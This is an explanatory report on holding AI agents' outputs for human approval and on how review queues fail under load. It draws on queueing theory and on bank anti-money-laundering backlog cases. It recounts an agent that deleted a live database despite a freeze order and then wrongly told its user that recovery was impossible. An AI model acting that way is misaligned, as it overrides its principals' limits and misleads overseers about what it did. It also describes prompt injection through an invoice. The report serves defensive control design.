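# How staged release of AI agent outputs fails under production volume

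## What is staged release of agent outputs, and why is it expected to work?

Staged release controls an AI agent's work by holding each output where it can have no effect until it passes a check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that relies on an AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The output may be a payment, a change to a program, an email or a filing with a regulator. "Staged release" can also mean releasing a new AI model to a few users first and then to more, which is a different subject.

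Staged release is much older than AI agents. Banks have long had one clerk prepare a transfer and another approve it, and agent builders have borrowed the method and some of its terms. The maker is the person or agent that prepares an output, and the reviewer is the person or system that decides whether to release it. The review queue is the set of outputs waiting for a decision, and the backlog is those past their review deadline. Utilisation is the rate at which items arrive divided by the rate at which reviewers can handle them. An agent can quickly raise the arrival rate, but the handling rate still depends on how fast people read.

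### One payment, from draft to record

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a packaging firm sends an invoice for £18,400. The agent reads the invoice, matches it to a purchase order and writes a payment instruction. According to *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin computer science lecture, a person should approve one exact effect at this step, never a goal. "Pay the packaging firm" is a goal, because it lets the agent decide the amount, account and date later. An instruction ready for approval specifies all three, along with its preconditions, such as that the invoice has not already been paid. The system then computes a digest of the instruction, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one digit.

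The payment instruction now waits, but this protects the company only if the agent cannot send the money itself. The lecture illustrates this with an accident in July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business that serves software companies. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, and the agent's credentials gave it access to the live database.

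Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its cloud platform, shows how a hold works in code. The program pauses, and the amount, description, requester and time appear on a list of pending approvals. In the sample code for expense claims, the reviewer gets a reminder after four hours, a manager gets the case after a day, and the request lapses after seven days. Somebody has to decide in advance what a lapse means. According to the UT Austin lecture, a reviewer's absence must never count as consent.

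An accounts clerk eventually opens the entry, compares it with the invoice and the bank details on file, and approves it. But the facts may have changed since the agent prepared the instruction. For example, another clerk may have paid the invoice by hand that morning. So just before the money moves, the system checks again that the digest matches and the preconditions hold. In the lecture's example, an approval also expires after 15 minutes and works only once. If anything has changed, the system stops, and the agent must prepare a new instruction for a new approval.

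The last step is to record who decided, when and why, and what the bank then did. The bank itself should report what it did, because the agent's account can be wrong. After the SaaStr accident, the agent told its user that recovery was impossible, but the recovery worked.

### Maker-checker and quarantine

Maker-checker, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, is the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes the version Citi offers its business customers. Once a company has switched it on, each eligible payment goes to a pool of checkers the company has chosen, and one of them verifies and releases it from a separate device. Kayhan, who manages fraud risk at the bank, recommends at least three people in the pool so that payments do not stop when one of them is ill or on holiday.

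*Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, defines the rule as requiring a second person who is both independent and competent, so a second signature alone is not enough. Regulators use the term more loosely. In the United Arab Emirates, *Article (2)* of the central bank's banking rules uses "four-eyes" to cover segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures, so two banks can both follow the principle and use quite different controls.

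Agents also change how many people check a piece of work. When an agent prepares a payment and a clerk approves it, only one person has looked at it, whereas two would have if the clerk had prepared it and a colleague had approved it.

Under quarantine, the system holds an item until someone clears it, either because it holds everything of that kind by default or because a filter flagged the item. A mail server that sets aside suspicious attachments is a familiar example. The flag usually reaches a person as an alert, an automatic request to look at something. Under maker-checker, every item needs a second approval, so the reviewers' work grows in proportion to the makers' output. Under quarantine by filter, the work depends on where somebody has set the filter, and most items may go out without any person having seen them. This saves a great deal of labour, but nobody learns what the filter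 misses without below-threshold testing, which means examining a sample of the items that the filter did not flag.

In practice, companies combine the two designs. When customers object that they lack the staff to check everything, Kayhan replies that they can restrict dual approval to certain types or values of payment. A company that does this filters payments before they reach its checkers. With a threshold of £10,000, a second person would check the packaging firm's invoice but not two invoices of £9,200 each.

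### Checks before the effect, checks after it, and blocks

Staged release is a preventive control. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, separates preventive from detective controls by their timing. A preventive control acts before an unintended event to avoid it, while a detective control discovers the event afterwards, ideally in time to correct it. In the example, the clerk's approval is preventive, and a monthly comparison of bank statements with invoices is detective.

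GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources, and to add detective controls where a risk calls for both. How well a detective control works depends on how soon the correction follows. A wrong ledger entry can be corrected at the end of the month, but money in a thief's account may be gone by the next morning. Banks can buy tools for both kinds of control. The tools in Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Utilize Secondary Reviews and Approvals to Mitigate Misuse and Errors* include one for reviewing payment files before release and another that a department outside operations uses to review batches after the bank has submitted them to the network.

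Some checks need no reviewer. In 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British banking regulator, fined Citigroup's London trading firm for weak trading controls. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of automatic limit. A hard block stops a trade at a set threshold, and the individual trader cannot override it. A soft block also triggers at a threshold, but the trader can override it. For supplier payments, a hard block might refuse payment to any account missing from the approved list, and a soft block might warn that an amount is double the usual one. Firms have a reason to keep some blocks soft, since unusual payments are often correct and a hard block would stop those too. However, the person who receives the warning is often the one who wants the payment to go through.

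A bypass is any route by which an output takes effect without the intended check. It can be a warning that someone dismisses without reading, a shared password, or an old payment system that was never connected to the queue.

### The forms the queue takes with agents

The most common form of staged release for users of coding agents is the permission prompt. When the agent tries to run a command or call a tool, the program stops and the user chooses whether to allow it. The queue is one item long, and the reviewer is the person who set the task. An agent's escalation rate is the share of its actions that goes to a human reviewer.

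An older form, used by programmers, is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can see and that waits until one of them approves it. An agent can open pull requests as a person does. With a draft outbox, the agent writes emails or filings and a person sends them. Payment approvals work as in the example above. Pull requests, drafts and payments can pile up while nobody is looking, which a permission prompt largely prevents by making the agent wait.

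A permission prompt needs somebody at the keyboard. The UT Austin lecture stresses that an agent running unattended, on a schedule or inside another program, has no one to ask, and that approval then exists only where the developers have built it. It sorts effects by how far they reach and how easily someone can undo them:

| Kind of effect | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | reading files, inspecting logs | automatic, with limited credentials |
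| Local and reversible | editing a private copy, running tests | automatic, with a list of changes |
| Shared and reversible | draft pull request | notify people |
| External and consequential | sending an email, putting software into service | a person approves the exact effect |
| Irreversible or destructive | deleting data | two people, or an emergency procedure |

A draft pull request ranks fairly low in this scheme because it changes nothing that people rely on. Approval belongs at the point of deploying the code, which is the consequential step.

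Commercial products use similar controls. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. The same 2026 survey of agent risk management cites Singapore's official framework, which lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-set limits as triggers for review.

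None of these designs sends everything to a person for review. Bengio and colleagues consider that impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. They also report that the developers worry about approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones.

### The case for the control

When a clerk reviews each payment an agent prepares, a wrong payment goes out only if the agent makes an error and the clerk misses it. If the agent gets one payment in a hundred wrong and the clerk misses one error in ten, one payment in a thousand goes out wrong, provided that the clerk's lapses are independent of the agent's errors.

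Kayhan applies this reasoning to four dangers. A checker may spot a mistyped account number. A swindler who has fooled one employee still has to get past another, and a thief with one stolen password cannot withdraw money alone. A dishonest employee is more likely to be caught, which may deter the attempt. Most of this carries over easily to agents. The equivalent of deceiving an employee is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An invoice could contain instructions to use a new bank account, and a clerk who compares that account with the one on file would catch the change.

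GAO acknowledges that dividing duties cannot rule out fraud, because two employees may collude. The argument also rests on the control's design rather than on measured results. Kayhan gives no figures for how often checkers catch what makers miss, and Citi offers the control to its customers.

The second reason is that approval makes a particular person responsible for each release. GAO treats authorisation by people acting within their authority as the principal means of ensuring that only valid transactions go ahead. If an approval records who gave it and when, an auditor can ask that person why a payment went out. This matters more when an agent prepared the payment, because an agent cannot answer for a loss or be dismissed over one. The record is less useful if the approver had no real chance to read what they approved.

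The remaining reason for staged release is that some harm cannot be undone, or nobody can tell beforehand whether it can. In the SaaStr accident, an agent deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The data was recovered, but neither the user nor the agent knew that it would be. No human had seen the exact command before it ran, and holding it for review would have delayed it by a few minutes.

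### What the law requires

Public authorities have largely accepted this case. The Australian guidance, which cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-signed in May 2026, advises keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The best-known binding rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rule would not ordinarily cover an agent that only pays suppliers.

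*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. This does not require staged release, because a company could comply by having a person watch who can intervene, without holding each output for approval.

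For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the rule is much closer to maker-checker. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the machine does not count as one of the two. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under national or EU law.

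None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

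Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee and no minimum time for reviewing each one.

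## What happens to a review queue when work arrives faster than it can be checked?

The mathematics A. K. Erlang developed in the 1910s for congestion in telephone systems also describes payments waiting for a clerk. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the handling rate, which queueing theorists call the service rate. Unless utilisation stays below 1, the queue keeps growing for as long as work keeps arriving.

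### One reviewer, ten items an hour

Suppose the clerk who approves an agent's payments takes an average of six minutes on each, or ten an hour. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average time from a payment's arrival to the clerk's decision is 1/(service rate − arrival rate). If 7.5 payments arrive an hour, that is 1/2.5 of an hour, or 24 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number of items in the system |
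|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 75% | 24 minutes | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |

Each figure includes six minutes of review, and the rest is waiting. Between the last two rows, the work grows by less than 6% but the delay doubles. The clerk's idle time keeps the wait short, so a manager who sees the clerk idle for a quarter of the day and fills that time with more work will lengthen the wait.

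The last column comes from Little's law: the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that the law holds because each item in line adds one to the count while also adding to the total waiting time. It applies to any order of service and to arrivals that rise and fall during the day. Any two of the quantities determine the third, so if a list averages 30 pending payments and 7.5 arrive each hour, the average payment spends four hours on it.

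The number of items a reviewer approves in a day also limits how carefully they can have read each one. A clerk who reads one item at a time and approves 400 in an eight-hour day has spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each. An auditor can calculate this from the approval log alone.

The formula for the average delay needs stronger assumptions than Little's law does. It assumes that items arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that no item leaves the queue unreviewed and that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue gets. Agents' outputs often don't fit the assumption about arrivals, and human reviewers often change speed as the queue's length changes.

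### Why bursts lengthen the wait

Suppose the agent runs overnight and puts 60 payments in the queue at nine in the morning. The average over an eight-hour day is still 7.5 an hour, and a clerk who takes no break finishes by three. But the average payment now takes about three hours to get through review instead of 24 minutes. The clerk's free time after three comes too late to shorten those waits.

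An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, from 1961, puts a number on this effect:

average wait before review ≈ u/(1 − u) × (A + S)/2 × t

Here u is utilisation and t is the average review time. A measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and S measures how much review times vary. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean, so A is 0 if items arrive at regular intervals and 1 if they arrive at random. With u at 75% and both A and S at 1, the wait is 18 minutes. Adding six minutes of review gives the 24 minutes in the table. If bursts of arrivals raise A to 5, the wait becomes 54 minutes and the total an hour, the same as at 90% utilisation with A and S both at 1. The approximation is exact only as utilisation approaches 1, though engineers use it well below that.

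Uneven review times also lengthen waits. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks take an hour each by hand. With AI drafts, a person spends half an hour checking each one, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that escapes the check and comes back as rework. Average human time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if the team was less than about 76% busy before it used AI, tasks wait longer than they did then, because a few now take someone hours. These numbers are illustrations from a mathematical model, not workplace measurements.

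### Twenty items an hour

Now suppose the company gives the agent more suppliers to pay and 20 payments arrive each hour. The formula for the average delay no longer applies, because there is no stable average. The clerk clears 80 payments in an eight-hour day while 160 arrive, so if each is due on the day it arrives, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After a five-day week, 400 payments are waiting, and a new one will wait a week. In Cloudflare's sample code, a request expires after a week.

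The clerk could cut each review from six minutes to three to keep up, but that would only bring utilisation down to 1, leaving no slack for a busy morning. Restoring the average of 24 minutes would take 22.5 reviews an hour, or two minutes and 40 seconds each.

Shorter reviews presumably catch less. Suppose, as before, that 1% of the payments are bad and an unhurried clerk misses one in ten of those. With 80 payments a day, 0.08 bad payments go out per day, or about one every two and a half weeks. With 160 a day and a hurried clerk who misses half, 0.8 go out per day, or four a week. Doubling the volume has therefore released ten times as many bad payments. Both miss rates are assumptions, and how quickly misses rise would have to be measured.

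### Five ways to respond

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, gives the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, V × L is 16 hours a day and C is eight. That leaves the company five ways to deal with the eight-hour shortfall: let items wait, add reviewers, spend less time on each item, send fewer items to review, or tolerate some items bypassing review.

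Letting items wait avoids weakening the check, and it may be the best choice when the overload is brief. If the overload lasts, the queue never empties, which is how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built up a large backlog of alerts. Waiting also adds work, because the longer a payment waits, the more likely it is to fail the final check before release, and its replacement then joins the queue.

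Adding reviewers works if the company adds enough of them. Two clerks can handle 20 payments an hour, which only matches the rate at which payments arrive, so the queue would still grow. A third clerk would cut the average time to a decision to about nine minutes, if all three draw from one queue and the model's other assumptions hold. Training, tools and hiring all raise capacity, but according to *Flow-by-Flow* they cannot raise it as fast as AI-assisted output can grow.

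A reviewer can spend less time on each item without extra budget, permission or anyone noticing. Doing so may be rational. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer weighs the harm of delaying everything else in the queue against the expected loss from a missed error, and reads a draft only if its apparent risk exceeds a threshold. Congestion raises that threshold. In one of their worked cases, a larger share of risky drafts lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong goes through unread.

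Reviewing fewer items carefully can work better than rushing through all of them, depending on how the company picks them. If the clerk reads a random half of the 160 payments properly and releases the rest unread, 0.88 bad payments go out per day, slightly more than with skimming. If a filter puts 80% of the bad payments in the half that the clerk reads, that falls to about 0.45. There is no such gain if the filter selects items based on staffing instead of risk. U.S. Bank, for example, once capped its alerts to match the staff it had. A fixed threshold also encourages people to keep payments just under it, as with the two invoices of £9,200.

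Letting work bypass review shortens the queue as effectively as a filter does, but nobody has judged which items are safe to let through. The people waiting for review can also start a bypass themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo note that users who find a tool slow may route work around it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that load, the system must introduce delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. If management doesn't choose any of these, reviewers will most likely hurry or outputs will bypass review, because neither requires a management decision.

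### Do people really speed up?

Classical queueing models treat the reviewer's speed as fixed. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) tested that assumption in two services of a large American teaching hospital. Across some 17,000 trips moving patients between departments, a 20% rise in load was associated with about 3% less time per trip. Among 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, who stayed 13 days on average, a 10% rise in load shortened stays by about 20%, or more than two days.

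Those results probably differ because the jobs involve different amounts of judgement. A porter can walk faster but still has to cover the whole distance, whereas a doctor can decide that a patient is well enough to leave. Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in their research review *Load Effect on Service Times*, call what the doctor does "task reduction", which means ending a service early or leaving out optional steps. They find it more common in professional work, where the worker decides when the job is complete. Approving a payment is this kind of work, because only the clerk knows whether the check was thorough enough.

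The office studies in the review also suggest that people work faster under load. Back-office staff at a bank spent less time per order when load was high, which the researchers attributed to them skipping tasks such as documentation afterwards. According to one model, each worker's processing rate at an e-mail contact centre could roughly double when fewer people were on duty, which is equivalent to cutting reviews from six minutes to three.

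Delasay and colleagues say that load does not always affect service time in the same way. One study they cite found that doctors responsible for more patients asked as many relevant questions and carried out as many examinations as doctors with fewer. In a supermarket that replaced separate lines with a shared one, cashiers slowed down as the queue grew, apparently because each could leave the extra work to the others. Reviewers who share a queue might also slow down as it grows.

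Kremer and de Véricourt's *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment in which people made diagnostic decisions while further cases piled up. Compared with the best possible policy, participants gathered too little information when the queue was short and too much when it was long, which increased both errors and congestion. People left to themselves may therefore hurry less than the best policy would require when the queue is long. But reviewers at work have managers and colleagues waiting for the result, and several field studies in the review found that workers sped up when others could see their pace.

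### What the speed costs

In the surgical unit, the early discharges did little measurable harm. Kc and Terwiesch attribute fewer than one death in a thousand cases to them. Sustained high load was worse. A week at one percentage point above the expected load was followed by stays about 2% longer, which offset part of the gain. After a week at ten points above, a newly admitted patient's risk of dying in hospital was about two percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%. This is a correlation from one hospital. There is no such estimate for patient transport because the hospital did not record errors such as taking a patient to the wrong place. A review queue that logs approvals but never looks for missed errors has the same gap, so its managers would see that work was faster but not whether more errors were getting through.

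Some of the time saved is later lost to extra work. In a later study of a cardiac intensive care unit, *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, patients discharged early from a full unit were more likely to return, and a returning patient could need far more capacity than the early discharge had freed. The same can happen in the clerk's queue. If each of the 0.8 bad payments a day takes the clerk two hours to fix, 6.4 hours remain for 160 reviews, and the time for each falls from three minutes to 2.4, so more errors escape and create more work.

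Rushed review can also become the standard. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, a study that calibrated a model of service work with interviews and archival data, proposes that service providers gradually do less for each customer and can lock a whole industry into falling standards. The same could happen with reviewers. Once a clerk has rushed through 20 payments an hour for a month, a manager will plan next year's staffing around that rate.

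Reviewers can speed up only so much as a queue grows. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found, in two years of data from 203 California hospitals, that stays lengthened as wards filled, then shortened as doctors sent people home early, then lengthened again above 93% occupancy, probably because the remaining patients needed the most care. Similarly, a reviewer who has already waved through the easy items is left with those that need the most checking. The study estimates that flexible staffing at busy times could have saved these hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

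Hospital deaths show a similar threshold. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2012) argue in *Stress on the Ward* that safety deteriorates suddenly once managers have no more ways to relieve a ward and staff have to ration care while stress makes them more prone to error. In records of 82,280 high-risk patients at 83 German hospitals, they found that mortality rose sharply at 92.5% occupancy, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2014). That figure applies to hospital beds and is not a safety limit for a review queue, but coping at 85% occupancy gave a ward's managers little warning of what would happen at 93%.

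## What have firms done when the backlog grew?

Some of the most detailed public records of overloaded review queues come from banks' checks for money laundering, because regulators investigate the failures and publish what they find. Software scans customers' transactions and raises an alert when one looks unusual, such as a large transfer by someone who normally moves small sums. An investigator then closes the alert or recommends a suspicious activity report, an official notice of a possible crime. American banks must generally file these reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts.

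Transaction monitoring is a detective control, so a backlog delays detection but does not hold up payments. The New York State Department of Financial Services' January 2023 *Consent Order* with Coinbase states that New York requires firms to monitor transactions after they are executed. Late detection can be costly. In spring 2021, a fraudster who had opened a Coinbase account in a company's name moved more than $150 million into it from the company's bank account in one day, converted the money to cryptocurrency and sent it elsewhere. Coinbase found out six days later, when the company's bank contacted it. An investigation eventually led to the money's recovery.

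Customers have no reason to complain about a backlog of alerts, but suppliers will soon complain if a company holds their payments. A queue of held payments is therefore less likely to grow unnoticed for years, as some of the banks' queues did, though managers will be under more pressure to clear it in a hurry. The regulators' orders also cover only firms that failed badly enough to be penalized, so they show how a backlog can go wrong but not how often it does.

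### Waiting, then hiring a thousand people

At Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, the backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025) with the company. Block had not foreseen how many alerts its new customers would cause. It had also installed new monitoring tools to improve detection, and the extra alerts they raised added to the backlog.

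Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began and 129 days before Block filed a report. Some reports took more than a year. Block paid a $40 million penalty for these and other failings.

Coinbase's business grew even faster, with 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. By the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. Like Block, it had failed to predict the volume of alerts and had too few people to review them. It told the regulator it would clear the backlog by the end of February 2022, and it hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" what remained. In April 2022 it reported that it had resolved the backlog.

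In March, Coinbase found serious problems with some of the contractors in its own quality reviews. In May it hired an audit firm to check three of them, which together had cleared about 73,000 alerts. The auditors reported in July that more than half of the clearances they sampled had failed the check. One contractor's failure rate was 96% in a sample of 186 alerts of one kind. Coinbase decided to re-review the roughly 11,000 alerts this contractor had cleared. In August it added about 41,000 from another contractor, whose failure rate was 73% in a sample of one kind of alert. In total, Coinbase had to redo about 70% of what the three had cleared.

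These failure rates are probably higher than the rate across all the contractors, because Coinbase chose three whose work it already suspected. A failed quality check also doesn't mean that the contractor missed a crime. But the New York State Department of Financial Services found possible money laundering, suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase had at first missed because of the backlog. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

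Haste may explain less of the contractors' error than the phrase "burn through" suggests. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 alerts evenly, each had only about a hundred to clear, plus any that arrived in the meantime. The regulator put more weight on how Coinbase managed the contractors. Coinbase could not adequately train so many people, did not properly track who attended training, and at first had no way to audit the contractors' own quality control. Adding reviewers raises the handling rate, but experienced staff who are already behind have to train them and check their work.

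Permanent employees can clear a backlog just as badly. In 2008 a unit inside Wachovia, a large American bank, closed about 5,000 alerts about cash transactions without referring any for further review. It closed them once the bank had filed the report that the law requires for large cash transactions. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), a later check of 100 of these alerts found that 85 should have been referred because they showed signs of suspicious activity. FinCEN concluded that the bank had put clearing alerts and eliminating backlogs ahead of reviewing the alerts. Wachovia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

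Coinbase could at least reopen its 52,000 alerts, which a company that had released 52,000 supplier payments with the same care could not do.

### Capping the alerts

Wachovia's staff kept the queue short by routinely adjusting the monitoring software so that alerts about foreign banks' accounts stayed at around 300 a month, a number that suited the people available to review them. These banks were sending more than six million wire transfers a month through Wachovia. Holding the number of alerts steady means raising the threshold for an alert whenever suspicious activity increases, so a transfer that would trigger an alert in a quiet month may pass in a busy one.

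The number of alerts was also a poor measure of the work, because one alert could cover as many as 30,000 transactions, and the average was 1,400. A company could create the same problem by letting an agent bundle a day's payments into one approval request. The queue would look shorter, but the clerk would have just as much to read.

When Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, alerts about foreign banks' wire transfers began to fluctuate and at times exceeded 500 a month. In an order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, criticised Wachovia for putting "too much emphasis on staffing considerations" when it set the alerts (OCC, 2010). After reviewing old transactions, the bank filed more than 4,300 suspicious activity reports, many of them late.

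U.S. Bank kept similar caps until 2014, about four years after Wachovia's penalty. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank searched its transactions with 22 queries (rules for spotting warning signs) and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. It had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this time, and still only 30 in 2012, for a bank with more than $340 billion in assets. One employee noted that staffing alone increasingly determined how many of these alerts the bank worked on, and called this "a risk item."

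From 2007 the bank checked what its caps were missing through below-threshold testing, which sampled alerts that fell just under the limits. If a limit is in the right place, few of these alerts should be worth reporting. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested had led to a suspicious activity report.

This was strong evidence that the limits were too high, and some employees wanted to lower them. It did not mean that half of everything below the limits was suspicious, because the sample came from just under them, where suspicious activity should be most common. The proportion could fall quickly further down.

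Lowering the alert threshold would have required the bank to hire more staff. In 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer had already forecast a 47% rise in alerts for a staff "stretched dangerously thin". In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped the tests because they were exposing a problem it was failing to address.

Besides the caps, another rule kept alerts from reaching investigators. After an account triggered an alert, the same kind of search could not produce another on that account for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. In a review of wire transfers in June 2013, the software had flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, but the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them for suspicious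 activity.

The bank later ran look-back reviews of old transactions to find what it had missed. The reviews produced more than 24,000 new alerts and led to 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million in suspicious activity. The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of those reports, and the rest came from other gaps, such as transfers by people who were not the bank's customers. Each review covered only six months, so the full number of missed reports was probably much higher.

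The look-backs yielded about one report for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every two transactions in the below-threshold tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because the look-backs covered other gaps too and a report can draw on several alerts. But they fit the expectation that suspicious activity becomes rarer further below the threshold. As a bank lowers its threshold, it therefore has to read more harmless items for each suspicious one it finds. It also has to decide where to stop, and U.S. Bank based that decision on the size of its staff.

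FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a related criminal case. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, the forfeiture would have paid for about 1,000 more investigators for five years. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and the OCC had repeatedly warned the bank against basing caps on its staffing levels.

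### How TD Bank's queue turned green

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, tried most of the possible responses one after another over several years. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes them. The bank admitted some of the facts in a criminal plea and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

In 2016 the head of a bank's alert investigation unit reported that the unit was more than a dozen employees short, but recommended waiting before hiring anyone. A year later the same manager asked for overtime and expected the unit's colour-coded status in internal reports to return to "green" by the end of 2017, but it stayed red. In 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 backlogged alerts and was handling fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits.

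In 2019, a senior executive called the situation "really concerning." The bank's global head of anti-money-laundering replied by proposing, among other things, to look for opportunities to "scale back review or investigative rigor" and to cut the time analysts spent on potentially suspicious activity. Reviewers often shorten their checks without telling anyone, but here a senior manager proposed it in writing.

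The bank had also hired contractors, whose work employees described as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". The status turned green in 2020, after the bank had added permanent staff, offered overtime and improved its procedures. The change partly reflected a real increase in capacity, and the bank cleared its backlog of alerts.

However, much of the work moved to another queue. Some alerts led the bank to decide to close the customer's accounts, and requests for closure rose by 62.5% in early 2019 as the investigators caught up. Until about that summer, one person reviewed all requests to close personal accounts. The bank did not restrict accounts awaiting closure, so customers it had judged too risky to keep went on using them. Between 2018 and 2021 these customers received more than $5 billion, an average of over $250,000 per account. The bank took about nine months to close the accounts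 of one brokerage firm it had linked to more than $200 million in suspicious foreign activity.

The closure queue also turned green, once in 2019 and again in February 2020 with the help of temporary staff, but fell behind again both times. The bank's managers monitored each queue separately, but customers could still move money until their cases had cleared both. An agent's work can also go through several reviews, and speeding up the first will not help if the second has the same staff as before.

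Meanwhile, most of the bank's transactions never reached the first queue. Its software monitored almost no cheques or domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments. These and other gaps left several trillion dollars of transactions unmonitored in 2023 alone. Old technology was partly to blame, but managers also rejected improvements because the changes would create work. At one meeting about high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase false alarms. Investigators could therefore remove countries that had become safer from the list, but could not add any that had become more dangerous. A later review of the rules for cash machines found that covering every high-risk country would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%.

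In 2020 the bank also dropped a plan to apply some of its terrorist-financing rules to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, because an analysis predicted too many alerts. A new rule for Zelle did not go live until February 2023.

When TD Bank tested a replacement system that covered more transactions, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. If the existing staff were only just keeping up, their utilisation with proper monitoring would have been close to 3. The queue's status had turned green partly because the software was leaving out so many transactions. FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and found it had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

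### Why a short queue proved so little

Managers at these firms treated a short or empty queue as evidence that the check was working. Coinbase reported that its backlog was resolved before it knew whether the contractors had read the alerts properly. TD Bank's reports marked a queue green if it was keeping up, and U.S. Bank set its alert limits so that a small staff could handle the alerts. But a queue can be short even when reviewers make bad decisions, and it gets shorter when a filter stops sending them work.

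Managers also had reasons not to look further. At TD Bank, two of the people who ran the programme listed keeping its costs flat among their accomplishments in annual self-assessments. At U.S. Bank, employees prepared slides for the chief executive in 2013 warning that alert caps could lead to missed reports and penalties. The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added favourable information about the programme. A cap is easier to hide from a chief executive than a large backlog, because the alerts above it never join a queue.

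Examining a small number of individual decisions was enough to expose the problems. Coinbase had to redo 11,000 alerts after the auditors sampled 186, and a sample of 100 discredited Wachovia's clearance of 5,000. At U.S. Bank, a consultant later looked at 68 accounts that had fallen below the alert limits and found no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity in 26 of them (38%). If those accounts were a random sample, the true share was probably between about a quarter and a half, and even a quarter would have been reason to move the limits.

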